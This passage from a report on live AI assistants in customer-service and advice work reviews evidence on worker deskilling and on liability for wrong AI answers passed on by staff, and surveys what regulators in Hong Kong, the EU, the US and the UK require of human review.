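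A smaller Korean survey was more negative. Lee (2026) reports in *S. Korea* that the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions questioned 168 workers between September and November 2025. About 61% said AI had made conditions worse, and only 1.5% reported any consultation before its introduction. One worker described spending an extra hour processing calls after shifts. However, the sample included centres without AI, and many complaints concerned systems that customers used directly.

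For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the UK and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. They recruited them through personal approaches, union contacts and referrals from other participants. The workers mostly traced their concerns to managers, workplace culture and the company's business model rather than to the technology itself. By that account, staff using the same live assistant could check its output carefully in one centre and hurriedly in another.

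More detailed logs could help an employer find out which is happening, but they would also increase monitoring. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), O'Brady says employers can already search AI transcripts for mistakes to justify dismissing somebody. If managers scored advisers on reading time, advisers could leave a draft open without reading it. O'Brady's team has studied workplaces in Germany and Italy where employers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals. Employers could still use team-level logs to see whether staff correct wrong drafts more often than right ones, and whether a tighter time target reduces that difference.

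## Skill when the AI is taken away

Records of work done with a live AI assistant don't show how well an adviser would do without it. An adviser who gets 85% of questions right with the tool might get 80% right alone, or 40%. To find out, somebody has to test her on the same kind of work without the tool, and preferably compare the result with a measurement taken before she first used it.

Even within a single session, people's performance with AI can be a misleading guide to their performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help only in the middle round. The researchers predicted each person's speed in the last round from their speed in the middle one. On average, the predictions were 0.22 correct answers a minute too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for those who hadn't. People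 chose whether to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused the difference, but an employer who judges staff by their assisted work would make the same kind of error.

### Three kinds of loss

An adviser may lose the ability to do a task herself, such as working out whether a student with a small child can get SNAP. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for losing a skill that somebody once had. It describes the remedy as straightforward in principle, because the person can resume the practice that the AI displaced. The loss is also fairly easy to detect, since the person starts failing tests they used to pass.

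An adviser may also lose the ability to judge somebody else's answer, which matters most for the adviser check. That ability may not decline at the same rate as her other skills. An adviser who reads quotations from the manual all day gets plenty of practice in comparing an answer with its source, but little in noticing that both leave out an exemption. Direct evidence is scarce. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people became less able to verify AI answers over three waves of a study, but this finding is based on how confident they felt, and people can lose confidence without getting worse at checking.

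Newcomers who always have the AI may never learn the work. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this "never-skilling" and also describes "mis-skilling", in which people uncritically absorb the AI's faults. A before-and-after test can't detect never-skilling because newcomers have no baseline score, so researchers have to compare them with people who trained without the AI.

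### When the software firm's tool failed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the software firm's AI tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, as an unplanned test of taking the AI away. In one outage, on 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take. The share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

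The researchers compared the length of chats during large outages, when agents worked without suggestions, with the length of chats before agents had the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it, but those with three months' access were clearly faster. The gain came from agents who had followed suggestions closely in their first month. Agents who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

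Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents had learned from the tool. If agents had only relied on it, they should have returned to their old speed, or become even slower, when it failed. The proposed explanation is that an agent who tries a suggestion, such as pausing to recap the problem, sees how the customer reacts and keeps what works. Before the AI, managers coached agents in a short weekly session and often told them to cut their handling time without explaining how.

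The contrast between the two groups of agents supports this reading. If customers had brought easier problems during outages, agents who ignored the suggestions should have got faster too. But agents chose how closely to follow the tool, and newer agents, who were still improving anyway, followed it more at first.

The gain during outages is also suspiciously large. Chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the tool arrived, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working, and a crash is unlikely to make agents faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the outage estimates are noisy and that outages are rare and not necessarily random, so the mix of problems may have differed. Some agents who had logged in before a crash also kept getting suggestions, which would make outage performance look better than unaided performance.

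Even if the estimates are right, an outage of an hour or two tests little more than what agents remember from recent chats. In a month without the tool, agents would face more of the unusual problems on which it saved the most time.

Speed also doesn't show that the answers were right, because the researchers had no record of whether individual chats ended with a solution. An agent who had memorised a wrong suggestion would answer quickly during an outage, and the analysis would count her mis-skilling as learning. The outages couldn't test whether agents were able to judge suggestions, since the tool made none. Agents who had the tool from their first day had no earlier chats to compare with, so the analysis provides little evidence about never-skilling.

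### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off on others.

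The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This six-point fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

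The study didn't randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried or been more tired. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test that explanation.

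*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with two other measures that didn't fall significantly. This objection is weaker. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but a 20% fall would also have been well within the margin of error.

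Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. The study's design supports this, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they hardly lacked practice. A doctor who gets used to a marker on the screen may wait for one even when the AI is off. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a slower shift, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise detection less and focus more on other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

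A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
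| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. After adjustment for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as at the start. These doctors also had well over a year more practice by then, which could hide some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in odds is between a 24% fall and a 12% rise, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

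Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline there either, although doctors may improve for other reasons over three years.

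An adviser who uses a live AI assistant for only some calls is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. Noticing an exemption that the AI's answer doesn't mention also resembles spotting an adenoma that no marker points to. But doctors search a moving image, while advisers mostly apply rules, and rules may be easier to remember from an AI's answers than how to search an image.

### Withdrawal experiments with chatbots

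Nobody appears to have published a trial that deliberately takes AI away from customer service staff who have been using it. Jia and Shan (2025), in *AI-Assisted Service Work*, proposed a six-month experiment with 300 representatives, who would have full AI assistance, partial assistance or none, and would try "AI-free" days. They have reported no results. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a study of a large technology firm that gave randomly chosen sales and support staff an AI that listens to calls and suggests what to say. They list "subsequent learning" as an outcome but don't explain in the public registration how they will measure it. The firm has since given the tool to everyone, so no comparison group remains for studying effects over several years.

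*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports the completed experiment closest to written service work. In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Straight afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others. Among those with less education, assistant users did slightly better than non-users, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 on the email itself, when they had the AI.

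The follow-up questions concerned the same case, so they tested what people had understood and remembered, not whether they could solve a new one. Still, 64% of those with the assistant had pasted in a complete AI text, so it would not have been surprising if they had taken in nothing. Heavy users wrote good emails regardless of how much effort they put in, but only those who put in a lot did substantially better on the follow-up.

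*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on new problems and found harm after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Participants practised fractions with or without a chatbot, which the researchers then removed without warning. On three further problems, the chatbot group got 57% right and the others 74%. That gap probably overstates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, and the chatbot had solved enough for some weaker participants to keep them in the study. In a second experiment, which selected people by a test taken beforehand, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

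In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers got 65% of the later problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the group without a chatbot. The groups had done similarly on the first test, but the chatbot users chose how to use it, so differences in motivation may explain part of the result.

### What may decide the direction

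At the software firm, the agents who followed suggestions most closely seem to have learned most, whereas in the fractions experiment the people who took answers learned least. One likely reason is that agents can reuse a good phrase or diagnostic question, but the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next. The agents also saw how customers responded. A benefits adviser often gets no such feedback, because a client who wrongly believes she can't get SNAP may never call back.

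Staff should therefore retain more knowledge after working with an AI that shows its reasons than with one that gives only a verdict. An adviser who reads the rule about students with small children can apply it to the next caller, which she couldn't do from "yes, she qualifies" alone. But the adviser has to read the rule, and on a busy helpline she may look only for the verdict.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people use the AI without restricting it. Their 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Some saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer, and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. Awarding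 more points to people who used less help had no clear effect. The feedback was randomly assigned, so this is better evidence than the comparison between people who chose hints and people who chose answers. But the result may not carry over to live advice work, because the exercise was purely for learning and an adviser with a caller waiting has good reason to ask for the full answer.

An adviser who works out her own answer before seeing the AI's gets a moment of unaided practice in every call, and this can also help her check the AI's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which students learned more from a language model's solutions if they had tried the maths problems first. If the adviser's answer differs from the AI's, she discovers a gap in her knowledge or an error in the AI's answer.

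It is unclear how much practice people need without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate audits of work with and without it. If the Polish result is real, working without AI half the time is not enough. AI-free days on a helpline would also leave customers with fewer right answers. With questions like those in the Los Angeles experiment, customers would get about 24 fewer right answers per 100 practice calls than if staff had a reasonably good chatbot.

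Old cases with known answers would be safer to practise on, and would let the employer test two skills. Twice a year, each adviser could answer ten old questions without the AI and judge ten AI answers, some of them wrong. With 60 advisers, the margin of error for a change in either score would be about six percentage points. The first test has to come before the launch to give the employer a baseline.

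### Where the next supervisors come from

Second-person approval and selective review both need someone who can spot a wrong answer the adviser missed. Before Caddy, a Citizens Advice trainee who messaged a supervisor saw how an experienced person approached the problem, and the supervisor learned what the trainee didn't understand. A trainee who asks an AI instead may get an equally good answer much sooner, but the supervisor no longer learns what she finds difficult.

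Caddy's original design kept some of this contact, because supervisors could add comments to every answer. A lighter check would remove it from the easier questions, where trainees learn the basics. The design also changed the supervisors' work from researching questions to reading drafts, so they too may gradually lose the skill they need to judge those drafts.

Trainees disagree about how AI affects their skills. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, about 70% of the 56 counsellors surveyed at an Indian text helpline thought the AI had improved their skills, and the newest were the most positive. Yet 11 of 20 interviewees worried about losing skills. One feared not being able to develop her own skills "when I need to shift to calls", where she wouldn't have the AI's drafts. Such a move would be a good test of skill without the AI, but the study measured only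 opinions. The researchers suggest offering a single empathetic sentence or a safety warning instead of a complete draft, so that the counsellor still has to compose the reply.

A small experiment gives stronger grounds for concern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers completed a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI. The trials don't establish how well trainees work without AI afterwards, which the paper names as the priority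 question for future research.

A shortage of good supervisors would take years to show. Suppose a helpline promotes advisers to supervisor after five years, and supervisors stay for six. If advisers hired from now on learn less, the first of them won't become supervisors for five years, and it will take another six before they hold every supervisor post. Until then, the helpline's results could look excellent, because the AI tool speeds up newcomers while people who trained without it still catch its mistakes.

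Managers may also find it harder to tell whom to promote. At the software firm, chats by the most and least skilled agents became more alike after the tool arrived. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. For comparison, the same agent's chats from different months scored 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that changes in what customers asked about could have contributed. But if weaker agents now write like stronger ones, managers can learn less from their chats about who could spot an error in a draft.

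The tool may also help the supply of supervisors, because fewer of the firm's newer agents quit after they got it, and those who stay may later become supervisors. AI can also train staff without answering for them. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial services company where an AI tool assessed call-centre agents' performance to guide their training. If such a tool works only between calls, agents still answer customers themselves, so their everyday results show what they can do without its help.

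## Who is liable when staff pass on a wrong answer

A saver rings his bank to ask whether he can take £20,000 out of a fixed-rate account early. The bank's live AI assistant suggests that early withdrawals are free, the adviser reads this out, and the saver moves his money. The bank then deducts £600, as the account's terms allow. The saver wants the £600 back from the bank, the bank may want it from the software supplier, and the adviser may be in trouble with her manager.

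No court or ombudsman appears to have published a decision about staff passing on a wrong answer from an AI assistant during a call. The nearest rulings concern a chatbot that misled a customer directly and lawyers who filed documents containing AI errors.

### The customer's claim against the firm

The chatbot ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading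 words".

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The firm must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but didn't explain why customers should have to check one page against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with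 interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88, because two of its sums are wrong by C$10 each.)

The saver's case is in some ways easier than Moffatt's. A court wouldn't have to decide a chatbot's legal status, because an employer is normally liable for what its staff do in the course of their work, as the lawyers' directory Best Lawyers notes in its commentary on the ruling. The saver heard the answer spoken, without a link to the correct rule like the one Moffatt could have followed, and had no way of knowing that it came from an AI.

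The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada helps the saver less in showing that the bank was negligent and in proving what he was told. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, whereas the bank can point out that a trained person read the answer first. Moffatt also had a screenshot, while the saver probably has only his memory of the call.

The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere either. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, by the law professor Hedley (2024), calls it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. But later decisions and guidance support the same conclusion. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google liable in June 2026 for false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, and rejected the defence that users could check the sources themselves. *Commerce Commission AI guidance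 for New Zealand businesses* (News Wire, 2026) reports that New Zealand's Commerce Commission told businesses in November that they are responsible for the information their AI tools give customers, even if they bought the tools from somebody else.

The fullest guidance in England is a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI, but not for the wrongs of the AI itself, because the law doesn't treat AI as a person.

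This distinction matters if the adviser did nothing wrong, for example because the suggestion looked sound, the quotation beneath it matched, and she had no reason to doubt either. The saver would then have to show that the bank itself was careless. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce's examples of probable negligence by professionals include failing to investigate whether an AI system suits the task and failing to oversee its output. A bank that never measured how many wrong suggestions its advisers let through might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, even though a person read every answer.

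The Taskforce thinks a court is less likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the firm's own if the firm clearly labels it as AI-generated and says nobody has reviewed it. The bank also can't easily use this defence, because an adviser who reads out a suggestion as the bank's answer gives no such warning.

Even if the bank is liable, it may owe less than £600. Damages for misrepresentation should put the saver where he would have been without the wrong answer. If he would have left the money in the account, he has lost £600. If he would have borrowed elsewhere at a cost of £200, he has lost £400. If he would have withdrawn the money anyway, he has lost nothing. Rivers stated the same principle but applied it loosely. He accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at full fare, yet awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which is roughly what Moffatt would have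 saved if the chatbot had been right.

The saver might instead argue that the bank had agreed to waive the charge, which would be worth the full £600. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be bound by a promise if the customer reasonably believed that the person making it had the authority to do so. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small UK firm's chatbot into an 80% discount. The saver's belief was more reasonable than that customer's, since he asked an ordinary question. However, he may struggle to show that the adviser was offering a waiver and not just explaining the account.

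### Why so few complaints mention AI

Few people would go to court over £600. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* similarly argues that people misled by a chatbot such as ChatGPT would rarely find it worthwhile to sue its developer. The saver could more easily go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints against UK financial firms and is free for customers.

In February 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI. It also cited a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England showing that about three quarters of UK financial firms now use AI.

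This is weak evidence that live assistants rarely mislead customers. The saver would complain that the bank gave him wrong information, because he doesn't know that the adviser was reading from an AI tool. The ombudsman would probably file his case under savings accounts. Complaints about AI are more likely to come from people who knew they were dealing with a chatbot.

Other ombudsmen's decisions have the same limitation. In July 2026, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Essex County Council (25 010 580)* (2026) upheld a family's complaint about confusion over whether a mother could be paid as her adult son's personal assistant. The council had to apologise and make a symbolic payment. The published summary doesn't mention AI, and there is no reason to think any was involved, but the summary might have read the same if a caseworker had copied the advice from a live AI assistant.

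The Financial Ombudsman Service asked the FCA to make firms explain to customers and to the ombudsman how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wanted clarity on what records firms should keep, how customers can reach a person, and how to handle disputes when no human was involved. The first request would help the saver most, since a person answered his call.

### The firm's claim against the software supplier

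If the bank pays the saver, its contract with the supplier will usually determine whether it can recover the money. The supplier may have promised a standard of accuracy or agreed to cover some losses, but it may also have capped its liability. If 400 savers each lost £600 because of the same wrong answer, the bank would owe them £240,000. With the supplier's liability capped at £100,000, the bank would bear at least £140,000 of that, even if the error came entirely from the software.

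The bank may have no contract with the application's developer, for instance because it bought the tool through a reseller, and would then have to rely mainly on the law of negligence. A&O Shearman report the Taskforce's view that the developer of a specialised application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. A live assistant could meet this test, since caseworkers and physicians in experiments missed most of the errors researchers planted. But the Taskforce's example is a tool for reading medical scans, and English courts are more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses like the saver's than for physical injury.

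The developer of the underlying language model is even less likely to pay. The Taskforce doubts that such a developer owes a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. This can leave the application developer in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle", liable to its customers but unable to recover the money from the model's developer.

If the bank and the supplier are both liable to the saver for the same loss, the bank can ask a court to make the supplier contribute. The UK's product liability law wouldn't help, because it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. It also applies to injury and property damage, not to £600 of lost interest.

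The bank's claim against the supplier may be weaker because advisers check the assistant's answers. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. A company that sells a live assistant can argue that it supplied only suggestions and told the bank to have staff check them. A supplier of a supervised agent would find this harder to argue, because the customer gets the agent's message before anyone can correct it. A court could also reduce the damages if the bank ignored warnings or failed to act when errors first appeared.

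### What can happen to the adviser

The saver has little reason to sue the adviser when the bank can pay. The bank could try to recover the money from the adviser, but it would gain little from a claim for £600. She is more likely to face a warning, a lower bonus or dismissal. An officer of the Communications Workers of America, a union, has reported that US call-centre agents can be disciplined for following automated scripts that break company policy.

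Staff in regulated professions have more to lose. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) ("UK" is an anonymous appellant) dealt with two immigration cases whose documents cited court decisions that didn't exist. According to the immigration law service EIN, general-purpose AI tools had invented the decisions, and the lawyers hadn't checked them properly before filing. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that a "very junior caseworker" had drafted the document in the second case. The supervising solicitor said his mother's illness had affected his supervision.

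The tribunal judge, Fiona Lindsley, said it was no excuse that junior staff had done the work, and the solicitors' regulator will investigate two solicitors, according to the Law Gazette. This is the closest ruling to second-person approval, because somebody senior was supposed to catch the error. However, it concerns lawyers' duties to a court, not compensation for a client. The bank's adviser probably has no professional regulator, and no tribunal will consider whether her manager supervised her properly unless the case goes much further than most complaints.

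*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to worry that staff will be blamed for an AI system's mistakes. It describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored recurring problems with a filter. Yet within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

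Operators are not always blamed for a machine's errors. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

The adviser is more exposed than those technicians, because she could see the suggestion and perhaps a quotation from the bank's manual. Showing the source helps her catch errors, but it also makes her easier to blame if she misses one. If the quotation concerned a different account, her manager can say, perhaps rightly, that the mistake was in front of her, even though she may have had only ten seconds to notice it while the saver was talking.

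One reply to Elish is that employers usually bear the loss. In the example, the bank pays the £600 and the adviser pays nothing, so she is not a crumple zone for the financial loss. But Elish wrote about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. An employer that pays for errors also has a reason to find their cause.

This reply is convincing for a single large loss, but less so for small ones. Suppose only ten of the 400 savers complain, and each had spoken to a different adviser. The bank pays £6,000 and retrains the ten advisers for "human error". The outdated page stays in the manual, so the tool keeps giving the same answer. The misplaced blame harms later customers as well as the advisers. The bank would find the common cause only if it compared what the ten advisers had seen on their screens.

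### Records that show who erred

To find out what went wrong on the saver's call, somebody has to trace the answer from the adviser's question to the words the saver heard. The error probably began where the first mistake appears in the records.

| First record with a mistake | Likely origin of the error |
|---|---|
| Question typed into the tool | The adviser, or a saver who described his account wrongly |
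| Manual page the tool used | Whoever had to keep the page current, usually the bank |
| Passage selected or suggestion written | The software |
| Adviser's edit or spoken answer | The adviser |

Deciding who is liable involves asking where the error came from and whether anyone else had a fair chance to catch it. A record of who approved the suggestion shows whether a supervisor also missed the mistake. The time between the suggestion appearing and the adviser reading it out shows how long she had to check it. The log should also include what was on her screen, because she can't reasonably be blamed for ignoring a quotation the tool never displayed.

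The bank has to save these records at the time of the call, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next day and the bank may later correct the manual. The record needs the date or version number of the manual page, since a link would show only the current text. Customers in England generally have six years to sue for negligence, so a log that the bank deletes after three months will often be gone by the time a customer sues.

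Missing records can weaken a firm's defence. Air Canada didn't provide the terms it relied on, so Rivers rejected its contractual defence. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Moffatt said an Air Canada agent had quoted about C$380 a flight over the phone, and Rivers used that figure to calculate the damages. He inferred that the airline would have produced evidence of a different fare if it had any. The Taskforce likewise thinks English courts could draw inferences against a firm, or treat the customer's evidence more generously, if the firm's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty.

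The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about government departments and the NHS. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) makes the Ombudsman accountable for the outcomes of cases, a governance board for the responsible use of AI, and individual staff for how they use the tools. The policy also requires PHSO to log all prompts, inputs and outputs and keep them for audit.

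The bank would need to record the call as well as log the AI's output, because the saver heard the adviser, not the tool. If the adviser changed "free of charge" to "usually free of charge", only the recording would show it. The recording could count for or against her, so she should have access to it and the tool's log before her manager decides whether the mistake was hers.

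## What regulators require of human review

The saver can claim his £600 only after he has lost it, whereas regulators try to prevent such losses. Most of their rules require firms to do one of three things: have a person review the AI's output, give customers a way to reach a person, or provide proper supervision by whatever means suit the business. The EU's AI Act and data protection law add tests for systems and decisions that can seriously affect people's lives.

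### Reviewing the output

Hong Kong has the most direct rules. Its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates investment firms, issued a circular on generative AI on 12 November 2024, effective immediately. According to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), the SFC had seen firms use language models to answer clients' questions through chatbots, summarise information and write research reports. The circular treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, a person must review all the AI's output for these uses before anyone acts on it. The investment firm must also keep checking the output for accuracy and test whether answers stay consistent when the prompt changes. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI language models* adds that firms with high-risk uses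 must notify the SFC.

If an adviser at a Hong Kong broker asks a live AI assistant which fund suits a cautious client, someone must review the suggestion before the client gets it. The adviser can apparently do this review herself. The stricter rules don't apply if she asks about the broker's opening hours.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued the circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* on 19 August 2024. In it, the HKMA tells banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the "early stage" of customer-facing use, so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. The circular doesn't specify when the early stage ends or what evidence a bank needs before relaxing this control.

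It is also unclear whether a live assistant counts as customer-facing. The circular gives customer chatbots and robo-advisers as examples, but mentions internal chatbots as tools for efficiency. A live assistant is an internal chatbot whose answers customers hear. A cautious bank would apply the circular, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the customer reads it or hears it. The HKMA's definition of hallucination also suits advice work, since it includes answers that leave out important information, such as an exemption for students with small children.

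Both circulars still seem to apply. The HKMA lists its own as current, and the SFC referred firms back to the 2024 principles in a June 2026 circular on cybersecurity, according to Timothy Loh's *Enhanced cybersecurity measures to address evolving risks arising from artificial intelligence*.

A firm can follow rules that require human review and still let most errors through. The US physicians who edited AI-drafted replies reviewed every draft, yet missed most of the faulty ones.

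### Reaching a person

The HKMA also wants banks, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out of generative AI while it is at an early stage and ask for a person to intervene. Where a bank can't offer this, customers should at least be able to request a review of the AI's decision. Banks should also tell customers that they use generative AI and explain its limits. If the saver's bank had told him this during the call, he could have mentioned the AI in his complaint.

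In the EU, Directive 2023/2673 lets consumers who buy financial services at a distance, for example online, insist on talking to a person if the firm uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advice. They can do this before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026. The directive doesn't bind the UK.

This right helps a customer who can't get a relevant answer from a chatbot, but it does little for the saver, who was already talking to a person. The directive doesn't require advisers to work without AI, so a customer who leaves the chatbot may reach an adviser whose live assistant searches the same outdated page. She will then hear the same wrong answer from someone she has more reason to trust. Like other forms of escalation that the customer has to request, this right rarely helps people who don't suspect a mistake.

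### Supervising the work

US brokers have more freedom to choose their own checks. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business, whether or not it uses AI. This binding rule is older than FINRA's current guidance on generative AI, which was released on 9 December 2025 in its annual oversight report. The report's section on generative AI is much longer than the previous year's, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

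FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that a firm could monitor an AI tool by storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of the model it used, and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias. It says only that monitoring "may include" these steps, so a broker could leave out human review if its supervision were reasonable without it. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* says that FINRA's report creates no new rules, but that its examiners will probably look at the issues the report raises. A broker that ignores the suggestions may therefore have to explain why.

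The saver's bank must follow the UK's Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023. The Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes communicating so that customers can make properly informed decisions. A wrong answer about a £600 charge makes an informed decision harder. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named manager must also take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in her area.

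The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine whether such rules could cope with AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, concluded that they could. It sorts uses of AI into five levels of autonomy, from a tool that a person operates to a system that acts while a person watches. It puts suggested responses during live customer calls at the lowest level, where it finds that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime both work effectively. It finds that they become harder to apply only at the fourth level, where the AI prepares actions for a person to authorise.

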